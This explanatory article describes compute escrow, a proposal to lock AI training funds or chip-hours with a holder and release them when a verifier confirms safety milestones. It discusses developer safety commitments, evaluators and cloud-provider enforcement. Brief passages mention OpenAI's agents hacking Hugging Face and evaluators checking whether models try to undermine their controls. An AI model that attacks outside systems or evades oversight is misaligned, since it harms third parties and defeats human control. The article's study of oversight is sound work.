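# Compute escrow: releasing AI training budgets on verified milestones

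## What compute escrow is and why it has been suggested

Compute escrow is a proposed way of paying for the training of large AI models. A third party would control the training money, or the processing capacity (compute) it buys, and release it in parts as the company training the model met agreed conditions. In the versions relevant to AI safety, these conditions concern risk. They might require a certain test result, an outside audit, or evidence of what the company's chips are doing. No such scheme appears to be in operation, and the few texts that suggest one are short.

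Escrow is an everyday arrangement, used for example in house sales. The buyer does not want to pay before the title is clear, and the seller does not want to sign the house over before the money is there. So the buyer pays an agent they both accept, often a lawyer or a title company, and both sign instructions to pass the money to the seller when the title transfers cleanly, or return it to the buyer if that has not happened by a given date. Neither side can then move the money alone, so the seller knows it is there and the buyer knows the seller cannot take it early.

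A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process text, code and other data for weeks or months, and at each step the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The company pays for electricity, data, engineers and the chips, which it buys or rents from a cloud provider. Much of the cost grows each day the run continues, so a funder can stop paying partway through. A pause delays the work and leaves expensive chips idle, but engineers save copies of the weights at intervals and can resume from the last one. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, planned for such pauses in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks. It undertook to test for dangerous capabilities during training and to pause before a model's capabilities exceeded what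 its security measures could handle.

Compute escrow has four roles. The developer trains the model and wants the locked resources. The funder supplies them, and may be an investor, a government, a donor or the developer itself. The holder controls them until they are released, and the verifier decides whether the developer has met each condition. In a house sale, one agent can usually be both holder and verifier because a title record is fairly easy to check, but judging whether a model is safe enough takes laboratory skills that a bank or law firm does not have.

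In a hypothetical example, a funder places $1 billion with a holder, divided into five tranches of $200 million. The developer receives one tranche at the start and must pass a gate, where the verifier checks a milestone, before receiving each of the other four. If it passes the first gate but misses the second, it has received $400 million, and the remaining $600 million stays locked until it passes or the agreement ends.

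### Staged investment, bonds and licences

Compute escrow resembles staged investment but works differently. In staged investment, an investor promises money in instalments and keeps each instalment until it is due. The investor can waive a condition if it cares more about finishing the model than developing it carefully, or it can run short of money and fail to pay. Escrow prevents both, provided that its instructions do not let the funder and the developer agree to drop a condition.

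A bond is a deposit that the developer loses if it breaks a rule. The deposit does not pay for the run, so a developer with enough other money can break the rule, give up the deposit and finish training. Escrow instead withholds what the developer needs to continue. One contract can both withhold these resources and penalize misconduct if the developer permanently loses the remaining tranches after a serious breach (forfeiture).

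A licence gives a developer legal permission but does not control its money. A developer that goes ahead without one breaks the law, but it still has its cash and chips, and the state has to stop it. The United States came close to licensing in June 2026. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a statement from the US advocacy group ARI, the federal government in effect limited the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Those measures applied to the release of models, whereas a lock on the training budget would take effect before the developer had a finished model.

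### Capability milestones and safety milestones

The condition for releasing the money affects what developers have an incentive to do. A capability milestone releases funds when the model or the company performs well enough, for example on a coding benchmark or in revenue. A developer that spends two months on safety tests before reaching such a milestone receives its next tranche two months later than it could have, which gives it a financial reason to rush.

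A safety milestone releases a tranche of compute when someone shows that risk is under control. Independent testers might try and fail to get dangerous help from the model, or the verifier might accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A developer that skips the tests does not receive the tranche. Developers will still want to pass quickly, and the tests restrain them only if there is a real possibility of failing.

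The difference is easy to miss because the mechanism is the same in both cases. An escrow that released training budgets based on benchmark scores would still work as an escrow, but it would probably speed up an AI race.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

Developers already publish safety commitments. The usual argument for also locking up their training budgets is that a company can change a commitment it wrote itself, and may be most tempted to do so when keeping it would mean giving something up. This argument rests mostly on two cases, both of which are more complicated than they first look.

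Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for their level of capability. Anthropic's statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, drops the general pledge but still requires delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic would wait until it matched them. Many of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations to the whole industry, which the company declines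 to follow alone.

Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for more advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one board member who wrote of moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", the kind of binding commitment that escrow is meant to create.

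In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy always had an escape clause, so this was not simply a case of a company breaking a firm promise. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency. The second version extended it to cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought an actual pause unlikely, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that nobody would follow. They also report that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Escrow would not remove that incentive if the developer still judged its own models, which is the argument for a separate verifier.

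Who can change the text matters more for escrow. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's own governance. No funder, regulator or rival has to agree. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a new definition of the threshold for automated AI research. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. By July it was whether models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or whether progress had doubled in speed for reasons that probably involved automation. The new wording may well be better, but a developer whose next tranche depended on that threshold would have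 been changing the condition for its own funding. An escrow contract would at least require the other parties' consent.

The second case concerns compute directly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". By May 2024 the company had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen anonymous sources that the team had never received anything close to that share. According to the report, OpenAI reassessed the team's compute budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, supported part of this account on the record, writing after he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

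One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is counted as 100 units, the promise could mean 20 units a year for four years (80 in all), 5 units a year (20 in all), or 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the last. Under the third reading, a team that had received 1 unit after a year would have had no grounds for complaint. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. It has since maintained that it is upholding the commitment, and critics answer that OpenAI announced the compute for the Superalignment team, not for safety work in general.

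If an outside holder had controlled a block of chip-hours for that team, OpenAI's managers could not have withheld them. But the holder would have needed to know how many chip-hours to release and when, and the pledge specified neither. Escrow cannot make a vague promise enforceable, though writing instructions for a holder would probably have exposed the vagueness in 2023.

ARI generalises from cases like these, claiming that within two years all three leading developers retreated from their own safety commitments or found ways around them. ARI is campaigning for federal rules, so it has a reason to put the matter strongly. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Its budget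 was not in escrow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the company's steps voluntary and hoped to formalise them over time. So a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay voluntarily, but it remains free to end the delay when it chooses.

Amodei and ARI both look to legislation as the remedy. Escrow would work by contract instead, so it is of interest mainly where no law exists or where a funder wants more than the law requires.

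### Where the idea appears

The most direct proposal is a short 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers. Its author expected a surge in donations for AI safety, much of it from people who had become rich through Anthropic, and feared that recipients would pass off other work as safety research. The post proposed keeping the funding in escrow until a laboratory supplied a zero-knowledge proof of its compute use, which would cryptographically show that a statement about that use was true without revealing the underlying data. Every chip would have an identity tied to hardware sensors and power readings, so that a laboratory could not hide a second cluster. An automated auditor, running in a sealed part of a processor, would monitor the model for forbidden acts such as attempts to copy itself. Funding would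 stop within milliseconds of a violation or a mismatch.

Readers voted the post down to minus two, and it received one comment. The commenter objected that philanthropic money mostly funds defined projects at universities, nonprofits and small research teams, while the leading developers fund their own safety work from revenue. Conditions on donations would therefore not affect the money that funds frontier training. The commenter did find compute verification extremely promising, but as a tool for governments to regulate frontier development.

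The objection defeats the proposal as written, because a donor cannot withhold a budget it does not supply. The objection does not apply to funders who do pay for training. The millisecond cut-off is also weak, because stopping a payment does not stop chips that the developer owns or has already paid for.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is for the United States to hand money, other assets or compute to a third party and recover them only if it keeps its word. In a variant, it would place many AI chips in a jurisdiction it had little control over and keep using them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest call this escrow, but it works more like a bond, because the deposit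 secures a promise about a country's behavior and does not pay for a training run in stages. They consider the idea speculative and far outside current national security policy, and they see difficulties in deciding when to return the deposit, how large to make it and how to stop a powerful state from taking it back.

Other explicit proposals are hard to find. Patell and Guest point to a similar idea in work by Harack and colleagues (2025) on verifying international agreements. *Launching a Smart Contract Based Service Level Agreement*, an undated guide from the vendor Chainscore Labs, explains how to hold a client's payment for a training job in a smart contract (a blockchain program that moves funds automatically) and release it on cryptographic proof. The conditions it lists include training time, model accuracy and guaranteed access to the machines. These protect the customer, but a dangerous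 model delivered on schedule could meet all of them.

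## How a locked training budget would be held and released

The published suggestions for compute escrow do not include a working procedure. The one described here is an invented example based on ordinary escrow accounts and on construction, where owners pay builders in stages and banks often guarantee the builder's performance.

In the example, a funder commits $1 billion to a training run that lasts 250 days and costs $4 million a day. The holder releases the money in four tranches of $100 million, $200 million, $300 million and $400 million. These pay for 25, 50, 75 and 100 days of training, so the gates fall on days 25, 75 and 150.

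| Step | Who acts | Document | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Funder pays the holder | Escrow agreement, with the milestones attached | 10 days before training starts |
| First release | Holder pays $100 million | Verifier's confirmation that it has the access it needs | Day 0 |
| Evidence | Developer sends its file to the verifier | Evidence for the milestone | 15 days before each gate |
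| Verdict | Verifier decides | Signed certificate of pass or refusal, with reasons | Day of the gate |
| Release or refusal | Holder pays, or keeps the tranche locked | The certificate | One business day later |
| Appeal | Developer or funder goes to an expert panel | Notice of appeal, then the panel's written decision | 3 days for the notice, 10 for the decision |
| Return or forfeiture | Holder pays out the remainder | Closing statement, or the panel's finding of a serious breach | Day 400, or earlier after a breach |

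### From deposit to final payment

The funder pays in the full $1 billion at the start, because paying in instalments would turn the escrow back into staged investment. Companies that depend on a supplier's software already use a similar three-party contract. Codekeeper's vendor guide *What is AI escrow* describes an agent who keeps an AI supplier's material for a customer. The contract lists what the supplier deposits, how often it updates the deposit and when the agent may release it.

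On day 0 there is no model to test, so release of the first tranche can only depend on preparation. The verifier might confirm that it has its accounts, desks and the names of the staff it may question. A developer has less reason to provide these once it has the money.

The verifier's time limit should start only when the evidence is complete. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If the verdict were due on a fixed date, a developer could benefit from that kind of delay.

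The verifier then signs a certificate, and the holder checks the signature and wording against the samples in the contract. The holder does not assess whether the model is safe. Banks do much the same with an on-demand guarantee, a type of performance bond under which the bank pays when the project's owner presents the right document. The International Chamber of Commerce's rules for these guarantees give the bank five business days to examine the document. Under a conditional bond, the owner must first prove that the builder defaulted, and the dispute can last for months. A training run needs payment to be quick, as it is under an on-demand guarantee, so nobody after the verifier is likely to catch a mistake in the certificate.

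A developer that disputes a refusal goes to a panel of experts whom the parties chose at signing. British construction law is a partial model. Either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days, and the loser complies at once and argues in court later. In the example, 28 days of idle chips would cost $112 million, so the panel gets ten days. The tranche should also stay locked during the appeal, rather than being paid first and argued over later. A builder can repay money it should not have received, but a developer that repaid a tranche would still have the more capable model it had used the money to train.

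When two parties claim the same money, an escrow agent can often hand it to a court and withdraw. A lawsuit over $400 million could last longer than the training run, so the agent would have to agree in advance to follow the panel's decision.

### What the schedule leaves at stake

At the last gate, on day 150, the developer has spent $600 million and $400 million is still locked. Suppose the verifier needs another 30 days. If the developer has reserved its chips and keeps paying the full rate while they sit idle, the wait costs 30 × $4 million, or $120 million, even if the developer then passes. Idle chips use less electricity, so the real figure would be somewhat lower. The developer also needs cash from elsewhere to cover the wait, because the tranche under review is still locked. If the parties let the holder pay the bill from that tranche, $280 million remains, enough for 70 days of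 training instead of 100.

The developer could avoid the wait by submitting a copy of the weights from day 120 and continuing to train while the verifier works. But the verdict on day 150 would apply to a model with $120 million less training than the current one.

This schedule is back-loaded, since the largest tranche comes last. A front-loaded schedule pays the same four sums in the opposite order:

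| Gate | Back-loaded: day | Back-loaded: still locked | Front-loaded: day | Front-loaded: still locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | $900 million | 100 | $600 million |
| 2 | 75 | $700 million | 175 | $300 million |
| 3 | 150 | $400 million | 225 | $100 million |

The amount locked is always $4 million times the number of training days left, so the two schedules differ in when the checks happen. Back-loading puts the checks earlier, so the developer has more to lose at every gate, which seems better for safety. But it checks the model on day 25, when there may be little to find, and has no gate in the last 100 days, when the model is probably at its most capable. Front-loading checks the model as late as day 225, but a developer that fails there needs only $100 million from elsewhere to finish.

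More gates would shorten the stretches of training between checks, but they would not put more money at stake late in the run. To raise that late stake, the funder has to lock up more than the training costs. In construction, owners often withhold 5 or 10 percent of each payment until the builder has finished and corrected any faults. A funder could similarly add $100 million that the developer receives only after the finished model passes a final test. Whether that sum would change the developer's behavior depends on how much the developer could earn by releasing the model early.

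### Terms that decide how the agreement behaves

If the verifier misses its deadline, it might be better to pass the decision after five days to a reserve verifier who has followed the run from the start, with the tranche locked in the meantime, than to count the missed deadline as approval or refusal. Counting it as approval would reward a developer for sending the verifier more documents than it can review in time, while counting it as refusal would let an overworked verifier cost the developer $4 million a day without giving a reason. The late verifier could lose part of its fee, which would give it a reason to be on time but no stake in either verdict.

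Missing a gate should normally delay the release of money, and the developer should forfeit it only for misconduct such as falsifying evidence. If an honest failure cost the developer the rest of its budget, its staff would have a strong reason to hide problems from the verifier. But if failure only delays the money, the developer can keep trying. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 10 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the model has about a 27 percent chance of passing within three attempts. The contract could limit the number of attempts or require the developer to show what it changed before each new one.

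English and American courts can refuse to enforce a forfeiture clause that takes far more from a party than its breach justifies, so the parties would need to record why the sum is reasonable. If the forfeited tranche went back to the funder, a funder that regretted its investment would gain from an accusation of misconduct. That is a reason to have the panel decide whether misconduct occurred, or to send the money to an outside body.

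The interest is small by comparison. At 4 percent a year, the locked money in the back-loaded schedule would earn about $9.6 million if every gate were passed on schedule, and a 30-day wait at the last gate would add $1.3 million. The interest could go to the funder or into the training budget. Neither the holder nor the verifier should receive it, because either would then profit from delay.

Insolvency of the holder or the developer could do more damage. If a bank holds the $1 billion as an ordinary deposit, American deposit insurance normally covers only $250,000 per depositor. Treasury bills in a custody account, separate from the bank's own assets, would be much safer. If the developer fails, its creditors can generally claim only the rights it had, such as payment if it passes the next gate. If the developer supplied the deposit itself, it and its creditors have a stronger claim to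 the remainder. Unless the original contract lets someone block the sale, creditors could also sell the half-trained weights to a company with its own chips, which could finish the run outside the escrow.

The funder and developer should not be able to change the milestones just by agreeing to. The verifier, or a public body that earns nothing from the model, could have a veto. Some flexibility is still necessary, because a test that was demanding on day 0 may be too easy by day 150. The verifier might be allowed to replace a test with a harder one after giving notice, while the level of risk that counts as a pass stays fixed.

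### Release by smart contract

A smart contract, the kind of blockchain program described in Chainscore Labs' guide, could replace the human holder. Another vendor, Secret Pad, advertises the same method to investors in AI projects on its *ESCROW* page. In the $1 billion example, the program would pay the next tranche when it received a certificate digitally signed by the verifier. The funder could not change its mind and stop the payment, and there would be no agent who could refuse to act or withdraw during a dispute.

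The program can check who signed the certificate but not whether it is true. If the verifier makes a mistake, takes a bribe or has its signing key stolen, the program can still release the $400 million. A bank cannot check the claim about the model either, but its staff can telephone the verifier, hold a suspicious payment or obey a court order. The parties could require signatures from three out of five verifiers, which protects against one stolen key but not against a test that gives all five the wrong result.

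Automation would also save very little time. A bank transfer takes at most a day, which costs $4 million in idle chips in the example, while the verdict takes 15 days when nothing goes wrong. With either kind of holder, the outcome depends mainly on the verifier.

### Who could verify

The closest existing role to a verifier is the embedded evaluator, an outside specialist who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Neither promised to give evaluators any control over training budgets.

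Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators start with less access. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.

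OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter author thezvi welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. An escrow verifier would have to do that kind of checking. Apollo's four months would cover just under half of a 250-day training run.

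Even so, an embedded verifier suits escrow better than occasional inspections. A verifier that had followed the run from day 0 would already know the model and the staff when the evidence arrived, and could probably decide faster.

Escrow might also ease the dispute over publication. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text. The escrow holder needs only a signed pass or refusal, so a verifier could block a tranche without publishing a trade secret. But the public would have to trust a verdict it could not examine, unless the verifier also published its reasons with limited redactions.

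The developer should also bear the burden of proof when evidence is missing, so a tranche stays locked if the evaluator could not assess what it needed to. Under its agreement with OpenAI, as thezvi quotes it, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. That is useful in a report, but a certificate must be either granted or refused, even when the evidence is incomplete.

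### Paying verifiers and keeping them independent

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR relies on outside funding, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. By contrast, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the evaluation work of Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group.

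More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that would rule out much of this. Its conditions are that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, do no other significant business with them and make no payment contingent on the findings. Evaluators should also have funding that continues after an unflattering report. Accenture's joint business group is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business.

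An escrow could meet the conditions on payment fairly easily. The funder would deposit the verifier's whole fee at the start, and the holder would pay it on fixed dates whatever the verdict. A hypothetical fee of $5 million would be half a percent of the example budget, or the cost of about 30 hours of training.

Evaluators also depend on companies to invite them back, so money is only part of the problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided power relationship between the two. METR and Redwood told readers of their report on the Hugging Face attack that they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had shaped some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings. A verifier deciding whether to withhold $400 million would face much more pressure, so the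 developer should not choose the verifier on its own. The holder could draw the verifier by lot from a list that all parties had approved, and the appointment could last until the agreement ends.

A government could supply that list. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers would opt in and receive protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. The certifiers would compete on cost and methods, among other things. Ball recognises that this could cause a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards. The danger would be acute in an escrow, because a developer free to choose its certifier would tend to favour the one that released tranches most readily.

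California took a step towards such a list when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, the law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a summary of an earlier draft, mentions a ban on conflicts of interest and a process for handling reports of misconduct. A funder could limit its choice to registered auditors, but registration alone would not show that an auditor can judge a frontier training run.

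Illinois goes further and makes audits compulsory. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that under SB 315 each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in AI safety every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which may not depend on the result.

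Those rules on independence could go into an escrow contract almost unchanged, but the annual audit is too infrequent to serve as a gate, since a 250-day run could begin and end between two audits. Another weakness is that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports (DLA Piper, 2026). The penalties are also small compared with the cost of a run. A summary by the software reseller Carahsoft puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and $3 million pays for 18 hours of the example run.

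*Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), from the technology industry group NetChoice, argues that nobody can yet carry out such an audit, because there are no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. NetChoice has an interest in the outcome, but Anthropic also says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Until such standards exist, the parties to an escrow would have to write their own test for each gate and agree on what counts as passing before the money goes in.

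## Locking the computing capacity instead of the money

Even a well-written test does little to restrain a developer that can pay for the next stage of training from another account. In the $1 billion example, a developer that fails at the last gate needs $400 million to finish. If it has or can borrow that sum, refusing to release the escrowed money only changes who pays for the rest of the run.

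The largest developers have far more than that. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to a regulatory filing covered in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. At about $184 million a day, the last tranche equals a little over two days of revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but it has large reserves. Its prospectus, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June. The company then raised about $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. It has promised much of this money to suppliers, with $69.8 billion due in the year after September, but it could still find $400 million easily.

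Other developers own their chips. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI, trains the Grok models in its own data centres. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts SpaceX's capital spending on AI at $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.72 billion in the first three months of 2026. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* that electricity is the only large running cost once a data centre is built. A developer that owns its chips and data centres could therefore keep training for a long time without the money in the locked account.

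The escrow contract could forbid the developer from spending money from outside the escrow on the training run. But money from different sources looks the same once it is in the developer's accounts, so to enforce this the verifier would have to audit what the chips were doing.

Compute is probably harder to replace at short notice than money. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX told American securities regulators in June that, because of a shortage, other customers would easily take its chips if Anthropic stopped renting them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers without enough compute. Both companies had reasons to stress scarcity. SpaceX was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic, and Anthropic was writing a prospectus, which is supposed to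 list risks.

Some evidence suggests, however, that a rich developer can find chips quickly. The Standard reports that Anthropic took on another $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. Much of this may have come from SpaceX. An unnamed "Customer B" paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the same quarter, and an anonymous source told Bloomberg that Customer B was Anthropic. SpaceX has not confirmed this. If the source is right, the purchase shows that one supplier had spare chips, which is weaker evidence that a developer could replace locked compute whenever it needed to.

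To lock compute, the parties have to convert the tranches into chip-hours. In June Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or a little over $5 per chip-hour if they ran all the time. The example below assumes that a chip-hour costs $5, that rent takes up the whole $4 million a day, and that each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. The daily budget then rents about 33,000 chips.

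| Released on | Money | Days of training | Chip-hours | Operations (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | $100 million | 25 | 20 million | 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Day 25 | $200 million | 50 | 40 million | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Day 75 | $300 million | 75 | 60 million | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Day 150 | $400 million | 100 | 80 million | 2.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Locking chip-hours also fixes the amount of training between gates. If rents fell to $4 per chip-hour, the $200 million tranche would pay for 50 million chip-hours, a quarter more than planned. Newer chips do more work per hour, so a limit on operations would be tighter than one on chip-hours.

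A holder could control compute through the cloud provider that rents it out, through a licence the chips need to keep running, or by keeping the chips in another country.

### Cloud providers as holders

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). When a developer rents this much, its suppliers could lock its quota of chip-hours and release more when the verifier's certificate arrived.

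The provider already runs the software that assigns chips to customers, so it could cap the developer's training account and raise the cap by 60 million chip-hours on day 75 if the certificate had arrived. If it had not, the provider could let the run save its weights and then cut the cluster to a tenth of its size. The developer would keep about 3,300 chips to find and fix whatever had failed the test. The provider could rent the rest to someone else, so a delay would cost much less than $4 million a day, but those chips might not be available when the developer passed.

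*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers can learn about their customers. Providers could probably use their billing records and basic technical data on how their hardware runs to tell whether a customer is training a large model or serving users with a finished one, and how much compute the work has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, they cannot tell what kind of data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A provider could therefore count chip-hours and enforce a cap, but a separate verifier would have to judge any safety milestone.

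Developers might also disguise what they are doing, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. Training already overlaps with serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the software adjusts the model's weights to favour those that score well, which means much of the training is the same work as answering customers.

Providers also lack authority. Heim and colleagues want the law to give providers duties like those of airlines, which must refuse to board some passengers, and banks, which must act against illegal transfers. The American executive order they studied had only begun to require providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Checking domestic customers or cutting anyone off would have needed further rules, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

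An escrow could get round this because the developer would agree in advance to let the provider cut it off, but existing supply contracts may get in the way. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly cannot be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, and Anthropic must pay even for capacity it does not use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Unless the parties amended these contracts, a provider that stopped supply after a failed gate might be in breach, or the developer might owe rent on chips it could not use.

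These three providers are also Anthropic's investors, competitors and customers. As an investor, a provider might want to release compute early, and as a competitor it might want to hold it back. It would be safer to give the provider no discretion and have it act only on the certificate.

A wrongful refusal would delay the developer if the provider capped only its training. Closing the whole account would also interrupt service to the developer's customers. Anthropic has warned investors that its other facilities might not make up for losing a large one, as Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports. The agreement should therefore cap only training, though it is uncertain whether the provider can recognise training.

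A single provider could lock only part of a large developer's compute. According to a Wall Street Journal list that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31 billion with Microsoft and up to $86 billion with two smaller providers. Adding up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX brings the total to about $458 billion, and no supplier accounts for much more than a quarter of it. SpaceX's share of the chips in use in 2027 could be considerably larger, because its agreements end in 2029. Amazon's agreement runs until 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

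Anthropic also has software that spreads its work across four families of chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. If one provider blocked a training run, the company could try to move it to another provider, or train on chips elsewhere that had been serving customers. All its main suppliers would have to join the escrow to prevent this.

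Google and SpaceX supply their own computing capacity. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such companies too, but a data-centre division would then be enforcing a lock against its own parent company. Anthropic is also beginning to lease chips directly and house them in buildings that other firms run for it. In that arrangement, the holder would have to be the owner of the chips or the operator of the building, who may know even less about the work than a cloud provider does.

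### The SpaceX clause

One existing arrangement is fairly close to having a cloud provider act as holder. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". The blogger Simon Willison reproduced the post in full.

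Whether the contract includes this right is unconfirmed. Roytburg reported in May that the formal announcement did not mention it and that it was unclear whether the contract did. The terms Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two companies' filings describe an ordinary right to cancel. Under the version Anthropic filed in October, either company may cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX argued that it did not have to file the agreements themselves.

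Even as Musk described it, the clause lacks most parts of an escrow. He did not define harm to humanity or name an independent verifier, and Willison presumed that Musk would decide for himself. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic and told regulators that it could use the capacity for its own models if the agreements ended, so it might lose little by withdrawing the chips unfairly. Musk has also given a purely commercial reason for wanting them back. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic's $45B AI Compute Deal* quotes a later post in which he wrote that SpaceX might need them if compute became "super tight", though he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

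Cancelling under an ordinary contract would take too long to serve as a gate. If the developer in the example failed on day 150 and the provider gave 90 days' notice, the chips would keep running until day 240, ten days before the end of the run. But withdrawing the chips immediately could do great damage if the decision were mistaken. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity from December, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that this capacity could end before its replacements arrive.

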